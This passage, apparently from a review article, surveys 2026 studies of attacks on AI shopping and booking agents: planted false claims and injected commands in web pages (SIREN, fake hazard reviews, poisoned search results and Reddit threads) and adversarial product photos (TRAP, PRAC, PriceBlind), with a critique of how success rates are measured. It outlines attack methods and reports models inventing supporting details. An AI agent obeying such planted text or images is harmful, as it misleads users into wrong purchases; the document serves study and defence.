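In one experiment by Zendel and colleagues, a keyword search fetched five pages for each query. The search retrieved a page with fake reviews for 98% of queries, and the target won 51.4% of those, or about half of all queries (0.98 × 0.514 = 0.504). When the researchers gave the model a page with the fake reviews directly, the target won 98% of the time. A test that skips the search can therefore produce a success rate almost twice what an attacker would achieve in practice.

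Multiplying average rates can give a misleading estimate of the end-to-end rate. When the search fetched only one page, the two averages were 59.0% and 61.8%. Their product is 36%, but the measured end-to-end rate was 30.0%. The figures are averages over two kinds of service, taxi drivers and jeep tours, and a product of averages generally differs from an average of products.

Filters raise a similar difficulty, because the share of edits they flag can overstate how much they protect the agent. In the tests by Nimase and colleagues, a model acting as a filter flagged 31% of the edits in one rewriting style. The average gain fell only from 0.125 to 0.108, because most of the flagged edits had not raised the target. If the filter had caught effective and ineffective edits at the same rate, the gain would have fallen to 0.086. A safer test runs the search, the filter and the agent together and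 counts the final choices.

### When 26 picks in 100 count as success

Kang and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on three models. They tested 100 altered images, each against three competitors, with 100 trials per image. An attack counted as successful if the model picked the altered image in more than 25% of trials, the chance rate for four images. An image picked in 26 of 100 trials would therefore count as much as one picked every time. The 100% rate means that every altered image beat chance, but it doesn't show how often the models picked each one.

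A result of 26 in 100 would also be weak evidence of any effect, because an agent choosing at random among four images would pick a given one at least 26 times in about 45% of such tests. The search for an altered image stopped once a candidate reached 25%, so a lucky set of trials could end it early. Removing the effect of that luck would require fresh trials run after the search.

Kang and colleagues also raised the threshold above 25% and reported that success stayed high, so many of their images probably beat chance by a wide margin. The average selection rate before and after the attack would have been a more informative main result.

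A chance-rate threshold also doesn't account for how often each item is selected before it is manipulated. Seip and Hein found that unaltered products in sets of five were selected 20.7% of the time on average, close to the chance rate of 20%, although the models consistently favoured some products over others. Kang and colleagues excluded images that were already favoured by checking that their starting images were below the threshold.

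### Other ways a success rate can mislead

Some studies count an attack as successful if any of many attempts works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such figures are not comparable with single-attempt rates. If each attempt works independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

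If a manipulation attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. It is therefore a mistake to compare success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. The researchers liken this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

In the study by Caville and colleagues, 9.7% of attacks put the target in first place on the first attempt, and 50.0% did so by the twentieth. The higher figure is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve, because a real seller could also check the ranking and revise the page. But it overstates the risk to a single later user, because the successful edits put the target first in only 80.5% of fresh sessions when the researchers replayed them. An average attack would therefore succeed in about 40% of later sessions. The study's rank gains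 use the best rank over 20 attempts, so they aren't comparable with the single-edit gains in *GEO-BENCH*.

Repeated trials on one page can measure the success rate for that page precisely, but they provide little information about other pages. Caville and colleagues ran 124 attacks on only eight combinations of query and model, and success rates ranged from 26% to 100% across those combinations. There were about 15.5 attacks per combination, so if results within a combination had a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction would give 124 / (1 + 14.5 × 0.2), or the equivalent of about 32 independent attacks. Nimase and colleagues accounted for this problem by using their 83 lists, rather than the 729 targets, as the units when they calculated uncertainty.

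With few trials, a difference between two attacks can look more reliable than it is. Zendel and colleagues tested commercial browser agents 20 times per attack. OpenAI's Codex browser chose the target in four of 20 trials with the fake hazard and in none with an injected command. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Microsoft's Edge chose the target in all 20 trials with the fake hazard and in four with the injected command, a difference that is convincing even with so few trials.

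When the agent answers in free text, someone also has to decide whether it recommended the target, often with the help of another model. If that judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of failures as successes, then for a true success rate α

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Recording which item the agent puts in the cart avoids most of this problem.

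Finally, a result may not hold for newer models. Seip and Hein tried the method of Kang and colleagues on four newer open models in a shop with five products. The models picked the altered images 17.6% of the time, slightly less often than the originals. This makes the earlier 100% a poor guide to current agents but does not refute it, since that figure came from a different measure in a simpler setting. Newer models could also be more exposed to some attacks, for instance if they search more and so read more planted pages.

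### A checklist for published results

- **Attacker:** Could a real seller or reviewer make the same change, with the same knowledge of the model, its instructions and the competing options?
- **Visibility:** Would a person looking at the page notice the manipulation?
- **Options:** How did the researchers choose the target and its rivals, and did they vary their positions?
- **Baseline:** How often did the agent pick the same item without the manipulation, in the same run and with the same settings?
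- **Harmless control:** Did the researchers test ordinary text, or an ordinary image edit, in the same place?
- **Definition:** Does "success" mean a purchase, first place, a higher rank or only a result above chance?
- **Attempts:** Is the rate for one attempt or the best of many, and did the successful attacks work again in fresh trials?
- **Exposure:** Did the agent have to find the content itself, with any filters switched on?
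- **Sample:** How many separate pages, queries and products did the study include, and does the stated uncertainty reflect that number?
- **Scoring:** Who or what judged the answers, and how often was the judge wrong for each model and each type of attack?
- **Date:** Which model versions and reasoning settings did the researchers use, and do agents still run on them?

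## Testing rankings and bookings against planted text

A hotel owner who wants an AI agent to recommend the hotel can plant a command or a false claim. A command works only if the agent mistakes text on a web page for an instruction it should follow. Developers train models not to make this mistake, and some companies also run filters that look for commands.

A false claim can mislead an agent that doesn't make this mistake. Suppose several reviews say that a rival hotel in Lyon has a dangerous fault. The agent opened the reviews to learn about the hotels, it can't inspect the building, and any guest would care about safety. If the reviews were true, dropping the rival would be the right decision. The agent treats the claim as evidence, so it can reason sensibly and still book the wrong hotel.

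Four studies from 2026 tested how far planted text can move the recommendation that would come before a booking. None of them let an agent complete the booking, and each defined success differently.

### SIREN: one edited page in a fixed set of sources

Caville and colleagues built SIREN to compare many kinds of edit under the same conditions. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four requests, each for a ranked list in a named city: the top five restaurants, the top three operators of a wildlife tour, the top five mid- to high-end hotels, and the top five restaurants for vegan pizza. This gave eight combinations of request and model.

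For each combination, the researchers ran a live web search and stored the full text of the nine to 28 pages it found. They then chose a real business to promote and one stored page that mentioned it. This page was an independent blog or guide in six combinations and the business's own website in the other two.

A second model, acting as the attacker, edited the chosen page. The model under test then received all the stored pages again, in the same order, and produced a new ranking. A third model extracted the target's rank and sent it to the attacker, which could revise its edit up to 20 times. Because the other pages and their order never changed, any change in the ranking had to come from the edit or from random variation.

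The attacker could use only one of 23 techniques in each trial. The techniques differed in whether the text was a claim or a command, where the attacker put it, and whether the attacker encoded it so that a person could not easily read it. The attacker could put it in the visible text, the hidden descriptions attached to links and images, or the page's metadata, which visitors do not normally see.

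The researchers tried all 23 techniques on the first restaurant request and the wildlife tours, and the target reached first place in 40 of 92 trials. For the hotels and the vegan pizza, they tried only the eight techniques that had worked most often, and the target reached first place in 22 of 32 trials. The second rate is higher partly because the researchers had already dropped the weaker techniques, but it still shows that what worked for one request often worked for another. The techniques worked less often for hotels (8 of 16 trials) than for pizza restaurants (14 of 16).

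Altogether, the target came first in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs. Each of the 62 successful edits was replayed ten times in fresh sessions, and 80.5% of these replays succeeded. Thirty-seven edits worked in all ten replays, and two worked in none.

In one trial, the attacker had planted invented ratings on a tour operator's own website. When Sonnet 5 ranked the operator second, it attributed the figures to the business with phrases such as "markets itself as", which would have given a user some warning. When it ranked the operator first, it stated the figures as facts, so a user would have had no warning.

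### Claims and commands in the same place

Some pairs of groups among the 23 techniques differ only in whether the planted text is a claim or a command. The table gives the average normalised rank gain for these groups, where 1 means a move to first place from last place or from outside the list. It covers only the first two requests, and the result of each trial is the best rank from up to 20 attempts.

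| Place of the planted text | Claims, Haiku 4.5 | Commands, Haiku 4.5 | Claims, Sonnet 5 | Commands, Sonnet 5 | Claims, both | Commands, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.917 | 0.042 | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link and image descriptions | 0.500 | 0.292 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link and image descriptions, encoded | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

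When planted in visible text, claims put the target first in 10 of 12 trials, and commands did so in 2 of 12. The claims included ready-made rankings and invented answers to common questions, which look much like ordinary travel guide content. Sonnet 5 sometimes described the commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from, but it did not consistently recognise the claims as manipulation.

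When the text was encoded, neither claims nor commands had any effect on Sonnet 5, so claims lost their advantage. Haiku 4.5 responded to both, so a hidden command remained a serious threat for that model.

The trials in the table cover only four combinations of request and model, two of each, and the whole study covers only eight. It therefore gives good evidence that planted claims can work, but only a rough idea of how often they would work for other hotels, cities or pages. Both models are Anthropic's because Caville and colleagues needed an interface that would release the text of fetched pages and accept an edited copy as a search result, and they found no other company that offered one.

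SIREN also leaves out the search stage. The edited page was always among the sources, but a live search might stop returning it after the edit, or might never have returned it.

### A fabricated hazard in travel reviews

Zendel and colleagues tested false claims that hotels or tour companies could make about their rivals. They covered ten travel services: diving centres, jeep tours, surf schools, taxi drivers, glamping sites, cooking classes, food tours, historical tours, holiday photographers and small wineries. For each service, they wrote 50 requests in the style of a traveller and prepared one page of reviews and listings, including fake reviews that recommended an invented company. An attack succeeded if the model named this company as its main or only recommendation.

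The fake reviews contained no commands and came in three types. One type reported a hazard at the legitimate companies, another said an official body endorsed the invented company, and the third compared the companies and named qualities on which the invented one was better.

In the comparison of controls described earlier, the hazard succeeded on 60.4% of requests, compared with 8.2% for the misconduct complaint and 6.8% for simple praise. Its success rate was 23 to 84 percentage points higher than the misconduct complaint's across all ten services and all four models in that comparison.

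The models' answers suggest why. An agent can pick the target because it looks best or because the agent has ruled out everything else. With the hazard, 97–99% of the answers that picked the target ruled out a legitimate company on four of the six models in the full experiment, and 70–75% did on the other two. With the comparative reviews, at most 28% did. The exact shares are uncertain because a model labelled the answers, and its labels for how an answer reached its choice agreed only moderately with a person's. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

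Zendel and colleagues conclude that the safety framing itself causes the effect, but their experiment does not separate safety from the seriousness of the accusation. The misconduct control rules out the idea that any accusation would have the same effect, yet the hazard was probably also the more serious accusation. A traveller has a much stronger reason to avoid a dangerous driver than a dishonest one, so an agent that drops the dangerous driver is responding reasonably to the stated facts.

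Nor did an attacker need to mention safety. The table shows the success rates for each type of fake review across all ten services.

| Model | Hazard at rivals | Comparison of qualities | Official endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
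| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The comparative reviews worked best on four of the six models. They worked far better than simple praise, perhaps because they gave the model a specific reason to prefer one company to another. The false hazard warning was clearly the most effective text only on Claude Haiku 4.5. A cautious model may therefore resist ordinary sales talk but still respond to a false warning. This fits Davidson and colleagues' result with truthful listings and an invented substance.

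Haiku's low average also hides large differences between services. In another set of runs, on jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours, the hazard influenced its choice in 52.7% of requests. If those results are typical of the three services, its rate on the other seven was about 10%. Testing only taxi drivers could therefore have led to a very different conclusion about Haiku than testing only diving centres.

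Other details of the attack mattered less. Moving the fake reviews from the top of the page to the middle or bottom lowered the success rate by at most 9.8 points on the three models the researchers tested. Fake upvotes changed the success rate by at most 3.4 points. When the researchers raised the number of requests from 50 to 200 in six of the services, the average success rate on two models rose only from 82.7% to 84.9%, so the original requests do not seem to have been unusually easy to attack.

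### Commands did slightly better without a filter

In the same experiment, injected commands succeeded on 66.0% of requests, slightly more than the hazard's 60.4%. This seems to contradict SIREN, where commands were much less successful than claims.

The choice of models may be part of the explanation. SIREN used only Claude models, and one of them, Sonnet 5, almost never obeyed a command. Zendel and colleagues averaged over models from four companies. SIREN also aimed to move a real business to first place in a ranking with many sources, while the reviews were meant to promote an invented company on a single page.

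So claims are not always more effective than commands when the model reads the page unfiltered. Filtering increases the advantage of claims, because the filters that the researchers tried stopped many more of the commands than the false reviews, as a later section describes.

Their small test of finished products supports the same conclusion. The researchers put a page of fake reviews on a website they controlled and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each kind of attack. The table shows how many times each agent recommended the invented company.

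| Browser agent | Fabricated hazard | Injected command |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Brave's assistant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The researchers could not see these products' own instructions and safeguards, so they could not tell which part of Comet stopped the commands or why Brave's assistant stopped neither attack. The results show that an agent protected against commands can still be swayed by claims. The test used one page and one type of service, so the rates may not hold for other pages.

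### The search tool decides whether the agent reads the reviews

All four browser agents read a page that the user had already opened. An agent that does its own searching may never find such a page. To measure the difference, Zendel and colleagues made collections of nine or ten review pages for taxi drivers and jeep tours. Two pages in each collection contained fake reviews about a hazard. A search tool chose one, three or five pages for each request, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered from those pages.

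A keyword search, which looks for pages that share words with the request, led to success in 30–57% of requests, depending on how many pages it returned. A dense retriever, which compares the meaning of the request with that of each page, led to success in 1% of requests when it returned one or three pages and 31% when it returned five.

Most of this variation came from how often the search found a page with fake reviews. In the settings where it found one often enough to measure, the model chose the invented company in 49–66% of the cases where such a page was found. The dense retriever mostly found other pages and did not make the model less susceptible to the fake reviews.

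This is useful for a company that builds an agent, because it can change the search tool without retraining the model. But about a fifth of the pages in each collection in this experiment contained fake reviews. The share would normally be much smaller on the open web, though a determined attacker would also write pages to suit the search tool. The experiment gives little indication of which difference would matter more.

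### Fake brands in real search results

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, studied an attack that companies were already selling. They describe a Chinese state television broadcast from March 2026 that exposed companies that seeded fake reviews online and could get a non-existent brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours.

To measure the risk without adding to it, the researchers collected ten real search results for each of 225 types of product or service, in 15 categories. In some of these pages they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest unchanged. They then asked each of twelve models to recommend five options. They counted a model as fooled if the invented brand appeared anywhere in its answer, a looser measure than requiring the brand to rank first.

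When the researchers altered the top three search results, the share of fooled answers ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral, a small open model from Mistral. The invented brand ranked first in 57% of the fooled answers and in the top three in 84%. It appeared in none of the 275 control answers, which used unaltered pages.

The title's claim about a single page is based on a narrower test of six open-weight models and three categories of digital product. One altered page fooled these models in 2–27% of cases when it was the first search result, but in only about 1–4% on average when it was further down the list. One page might do more harm in other categories, since digital products were among the hardest to attack in the main experiment, but the researchers did not test this.

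For travellers, the differences between categories matter more than the overall rate. With three altered pages, the models recommended the invented name in 81.7% of answers about places to eat, 60.6% for personal services and 31.7% for hospitality, compared with 22.8% for phones and computers. All the local services were in Shenzhen. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment in English with restaurants in San Francisco, the rate was 87%.

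Luo and Chen also asked six models for recommendations without giving them any pages. The less the models agreed with one another about a category, the more easily altered pages fooled them (the correlation was −0.65). Most models can name the major phone makers, so an unknown name stands out, but few have a settled view of the best noodle shop in one district of Shenzhen. This suggests that the risk for the Lyon booking is greater among small independent hotels than among large chains, though the study did not compare the two.

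Replacing a brand name is convenient for a controlled test, but a hotel owner could not do it to other people's pages. The invented brand also gets all the praise written for the real one. The researchers therefore tried two changes that were more realistic, altering the top three pages for a third of the products. Adding a promotional paragraph to each page fooled the models in 25% of cases on average, and replacing each page with an invented review article fooled them in 78%, compared with 38% for brand replacement on the same products.

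The planted paragraph fooled most models less often than the replaced names did, probably because the page still named real brands, though it also mentioned the fake one less often. The paragraphs were more effective than the replaced names against two models, fooling Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. A test with only one kind of planted text could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

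The models also made up supporting details. In answers about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both wrote that online communities often recommended the invented brand, although none of the altered pages contained this claim. Such a detail could persuade a user that the agent had found independent support for the recommendation.

### A short sentence on a discussion page

An attacker may not need to publish a new page if agents keep returning to an old one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. They found that although these agents compare many pages, different questions on the same topic often led them to the same few discussion threads and videos on sites such as Reddit and YouTube.

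They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using the model GPT-4o-mini. For each topic they chose the user-written page that the system found most often. Whenever a search returned this page, they added about 13 words to the short extract that the system received, recommending an invented product, business or service. They changed nothing on the live web.

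The searches returned the chosen page in 57–76% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 38–51% of the reports from those runs. The risk a user would face is the share of all reports that contained the name, which was 30.7% for Co-STORM (60.6% × 50.6%), 37.1% for STORM and 21.7% for OmniThink.

A mention is a weaker result than a booking, because the report might list an invented restaurant after three real ones, and the reader might choose any of them. But the attacker wrote only one sentence and did not know the exact question.

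The short extracts may also have made the attack easier, since the 13 planted words were about half the length of a typical extract. In a second test, the systems received whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The planted text then made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved. The invented name still appeared in 18–31% of all reports.

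The topic made a large difference. When Co-STORM found the altered page, it named the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but the invented cryptocurrency investment in only 30%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency investment. The researchers suggest that a model may be more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of an unknown local business. There were few reports per topic, but Luo and Chen found a similar difference between restaurants and phones.

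After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already planting text there for AI systems to find, and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions that people had asked in such communities. Co-STORM found an altered page for 21.5% of the questions and named an invented supplement in 10% of its reports. The rate is lower than in the main test, but acting on even one of these reports could hurt a user.

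The researchers did not attack commercial deep-research products, because that would have meant putting false information on the real web. They could only count the sources that the products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's product may therefore be less exposed to this attack, but it may read pages that it doesn't cite.

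### Where the four studies agree

All four studies found that ordinary-looking text containing no command can change a recommendation, even though they used different models, languages and ways of planting the text. This agreement is stronger evidence than any one study's success rate. The rates are not comparable because they measure different outcomes: first place, a main recommendation, a place in a list of five, and a mention in a report.

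SIREN's 50% and the 2–27% that Luo and Chen found for one altered page come from different kinds of attack. The SIREN attacker could try 20 times, and most of its successes came after the first attempt. Luo and Chen made one simple change and did not try to improve it. The two results are compatible if one simple edit seldom works but repeated attempts often find one that does.

The studies also suggest that planted text influences an agent most when the agent has little other information. The invented companies did well among restaurants and small tour operators, which few models have information about from training. Users are also most likely to want help with these choices.

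Getting the planted text to the agent was a separate obstacle for the attacker wherever the researchers measured it. Fake reviews succeeded 57% of the time with one search tool and 1% with another, and an altered page had little effect in searches for digital products unless it was the first result. A page's rank in the results seems to matter more than where the text appears on the page, since fake reviews in the middle of a page did nearly as well as those at the top.

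In the benchmark that Nimase and colleagues ran, the strongest rewrites in ordinary, fluent prose also moved a product further up the ranking than strings of words that an algorithm had optimised using the model's weights. One style of rewriting had an average gain of 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.279 on Mistral 7B, although the order of the methods was similar on both. A test on one model may therefore show which kinds of text to worry about, but not how large their effect would be on another model.

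### Whether newer and stronger models resist better

SIREN provides the best evidence that newer models resist manipulation better. In the trials with all 23 techniques, the target reached first place in 28 of 46 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 of 46 with the newer, more capable Claude Sonnet 5. When successful edits were replayed, the target kept first place in 93.6% of replays on Haiku 4.5 and 58.3% on Sonnet 5.

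The two models had read different pages in these trials, so Caville and colleagues also replayed some successful edits on both models with the same sources. For the vegan pizza request, edits developed against Haiku 4.5 worked on Sonnet 5 in only 17.5% of replays, while edits developed against Sonnet 5 worked on Haiku 4.5 every time. An attacker could therefore develop an edit against Sonnet 5, which is harder to manipulate, and use it on Haiku 4.5.

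But Sonnet 5 was no safer against the eight selected techniques, most of which used claims. They succeeded in 11 of 16 trials on each model. Much of Sonnet 5's advantage in the full set came from ignoring commands and encoded text, which a patient attacker would soon stop using.

Luo and Chen's results give even less reason to expect stronger models to solve the problem. Three altered pages fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.4% of cases and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in 13.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally badly, at 47.6% and 49.8%. GPT-5.4 did better than the older o4-mini, at 20.9% against 28.4%.

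Both Gemini models did much worse in English than in Chinese. Over three categories, the invented brand appeared in 87% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's English answers and 60% of Gemini 3 Flash's, with 30 answers from each model. In the matching Chinese categories, the rates were 47% and 22%. Gemini 3 Flash had seemed the most resistant model in Chinese, so a good result in one language is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

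Switching reasoning on did not help either. Luo and Chen ran two small open models on the same pages with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of fooled answers from 38.7% to 56.9% on Qwen3.5-9B, and from 71.6% to 80.4% on GLM-4.6V-Flash. Longer reasoning may give a model more grounds to accept a false claim. Yet among the answers from six open models, those that mentioned the invented brand and rejected it contained about six times as much reasoning as those that recommended it. Long reasoning may help when a model uses it to question the source, but switching reasoning on did not make the models do this.

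Wadi and Ma found that higher reasoning effort made an agent's choice depend less on a listing's position. Raising it could make the agent fairer to honest sellers but also easier for dishonest ones to mislead, which complicates the advice for companies that run agents. None of these studies measured both effects on one model.

A buyer can learn little from a single ranking of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant of the six models tested with fake reviews, but the easier to influence of the two tested with SIREN. The most capable models in the four studies were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and several of their developers have since released newer models. To find out whether a newer model is safer for hotel bookings, a company would have to test it on hotel pages, in its users' languages, with both false claims and commands.

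## Testing choices against altered images

A hotel owner can change the photographs in a listing as well as the text, and photographs are harder to check. A reader can see what a false sentence claims, but may see no difference between an altered photograph and the original, even when the alteration changes a vision-language model's answer.

### How a photograph becomes numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. A vision-language model passes these values through a vision encoder, a network that cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The language model then receives these lists in one sequence with the words of the request and the page.

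Many vision encoders come from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, or from similar training. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces an embedding, a single list of numbers that represents the whole picture or the whole phrase, and both kinds of embedding have the same length. During training, CLIP received many photographs with their captions. If s(i, j) is the similarity between the embeddings of photograph i and caption j, training lowers this quantity for each matching pair:

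L = −½ · [ log( exp(s(i,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)) ) + log( exp(s(i,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,i)) ) ]

The first fraction compares the right caption for one photograph with all the captions, and the second compares the right photograph for one caption with all the photographs. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 5 with its own caption and similarities of 3 and 2 with two others. The first fraction is then 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1 + 7.4), or 84%. Training pushes it towards 100% by moving matching embeddings together and the others apart.

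CLIP represents images and words as numbers in one shared space, where a photograph of an elegant hotel room lies close to the words "elegant hotel room". CLIP is public, so an attacker can measure how close a photograph is to any phrase and then adjust the photograph to bring it closer.

The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would bring the photograph's embedding nearer to the phrase. The attacker then moves all the values slightly in the helpful direction and repeats this many times, keeping the total change to each value within a fixed limit, commonly 8 steps out of 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the embedding when they all move it in the same direction.

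### Why a change made on one model can work on another

An attacker usually can't do this calculation on a commercial model, because it requires the model's weights. The attacker can instead tune the picture on public models and hope the effect carries over to the commercial one. Researchers call this carryover transfer. It is plausible because many encoders learned from similar pictures and captions with similar training methods.

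In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tuned random noise on public CLIP models to match a phrase about Elon Musk smoking. (This is not the Zhang who led the deep-research tests.) A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible in the noise, along with fragments of the words. The result is a clue to what carries over between models. The tuning had apparently put features of the idea itself into the image, and a different encoder could detect these too.

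Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, altered photographs so that public CLIP models would mistake one thing for another, such as a cat for a dog. They then asked other models to describe the photographs, to measure how often the changes worked on them too. The changes succeeded in 70.0% of cases on Qwen-2.5VL, 65.8% on GPT-4o, 62.5% on GPT-4.1 and 30.0% on Pixtral-Large. On GPT-4.1, they succeeded in 95% of cases for cats and dogs but only 45% for bicycles and motorcycles.

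Tuning an image on several models at once makes it more likely to fool other models, since it favours changes that don't depend on one model's quirks. In the price test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026), pictures tuned on one open model fooled GPT-4o in 13% of cases, and pictures tuned on more than one fooled it in 41%.

### Pixel changes and visible edits

An attacker who makes small pixel changes relies on people not noticing them, and the photograph still shows the same room. A natural-looking edit is visible, but people have no reason to find it odd. For example, the owner might brighten the room, tidy the bed or replace the view. Some of these edits are ordinary marketing, and others show guests a room that doesn't exist.

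An attacker can also plant a claim in a product photo. In a test with a GPT-5 shopping agent, *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) added false bestseller badges to the photo of the agent's least preferred product, a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi, without changing the page's text or ratings. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss such a badge.

### TRAP: redrawing an unattractive picture

TRAP, the method of Kang and colleagues, redraws the whole picture. It starts with a photograph that the model seldom chooses and a phrase for the impression the new picture should give, such as "premium quality". It then searches for a new embedding that makes the following sum as small as possible:

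L = λ₁·L_look + λ₂·L_meaning + λ₃·L_identity

- **L_look** is the visible difference between the new picture and the original, according to a standard measure called LPIPS.
- **L_meaning** is 1 − cos(e_new, e_phrase), where e_new and e_phrase are the embeddings of the new picture and the phrase. It reaches zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction.
- **L_identity** is the squared distance between the distinctive parts of the old and new embeddings. A small extra network separates these parts, which cover details such as colour and shape, from the part related to the phrase. Without this term, every picture of an apple might turn into the same red blob.
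- **λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃** set how much each term counts.

TRAP uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to turn the embedding into a picture, with the original photograph as a starting point. It then calculates the three terms, adjusts the embedding and draws again, 20 times in each round. At the end of a round, it places the result in a row with three rival pictures and asks the target model to choose one. It asks 100 times, shuffling the order each time. The search ends when the picture reaches the chance rate, or after 20 rounds. A single photograph can therefore take up to 2,000 questions to the target model and, at about 200 seconds a round, more than an hour of computing.

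One step in TRAP doesn't seem to do what Kang and colleagues intend. TRAP maps the most relevant regions of the picture to concentrate the edits there, but it averages the map into a single number before using it, and that number can't carry information about where to edit.

All 100 altered pictures beat the chance rate, the study's lenient criterion for success, on each of the three open models tested: LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma3-8B and Mistral-small-3.1-24B. When Stable Diffusion redrew the same photographs without the search, only 18–24% met this criterion, so most of the effect came from the search rather than the redrawing. A rival method that changes pixels by trial and error reached 22–36%.

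The test was far from a real booking. The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and had no prices, reviews or shop page around them. Kang and colleagues note that they assume the agent, like CLIP, prefers pictures whose embeddings are close to the phrase. An agent that compares cancellation terms may behave quite differently.

A poster for the study by Kang and colleagues at the NeurIPS 2025 conference lists three more models, including GPT-4o, and two more sets of images. In the webshop retest by Seip and Hein, TRAP's pictures did slightly worse than the originals. They often looked unnatural, which may be why the newer models avoided them.

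### Attacks with access to the weights

Seip and Hein's own attack, PRAC, works much better than TRAP in a shop but needs the model's weights. As a model writes its answer, it gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, that affects how much the part contributes. PRAC changes the pixels of one product photo to increase

share = attention on the target photo / attention on the whole screenshot

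The attacker doesn't know where the photo will appear or which rivals will surround it, so PRAC averages over every position and many sets of rivals. Across four open models, the altered photos raised the selection rate in the five-product shop from 20.7% to 83.7%. One model, Kimi-VL, normally favoured the first product, but the altered photo overcame that preference.

Seip and Hein also built a booking site resembling Airbnb. The agent chose among eight listings, each with a price, rating and room type, so the photo was smaller on the screen and the agent had more information to consider besides the photo. The table shows how often each model chose the target.

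| Model | Original photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 8.8% | 89.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 13.9% | 54.1% |
| EvoCUA | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 9.8% | 25.5% |
| Average | 11.2% | 50.5% |

The two models with the smallest increases, EvoCUA and GLM-4.6V, write out their reasoning before choosing. This may have helped them use the other details of the listing, but four models are too few to tell.

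Attackers may not need the exact model that a booking company runs, because companies often train an open model further for their own purposes. In one of the shop settings, photos tuned on the original Qwen3-VL still won 93–94% of the time on two models derived from it, and 57.8% of the time on a third. But on two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, photos tuned on three open models at once won at rates within a few percentage points of the untampered rate.

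Qian and Kang told agents to buy the cheapest item, so that a wrong choice would clearly hurt the user. Each of their 200 scenarios had a cheap item and an expensive one. Their attack, PriceBlind, altered the photo of the expensive item, which made a click on that item more likely and moved the photo's embedding towards the average embedding of 500 cheap products.

With the attack, two agents built on open models chose the expensive item in 82% and 79% of scenarios, compared with 4% without it. In some explanations after successful attacks, the agent acknowledged a price of $499 but still described the item as the basic option. In others, it assigned a neighbouring item's price to the target. In one of the models, attention on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11 while attention on the picture rose from 0.32 to 0.58, which fits the idea that the picture outweighed the price.

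Pictures tuned on open models also made three commercial models choose the expensive item: GPT-4o in 41% of scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%. Without the attack, each did so in 2%. But all three models are now old, and in the test they only had to give the location of one click. The attacker also needed to know the page layout, and a merchant who only uploads a photo may not know it.

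In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) let agents complete the purchase in a mock shop, with 630 trials for each attack and model. The changes to the photos were up to 16 steps, twice as large as Seip and Hein's. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent bought the right product.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
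| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
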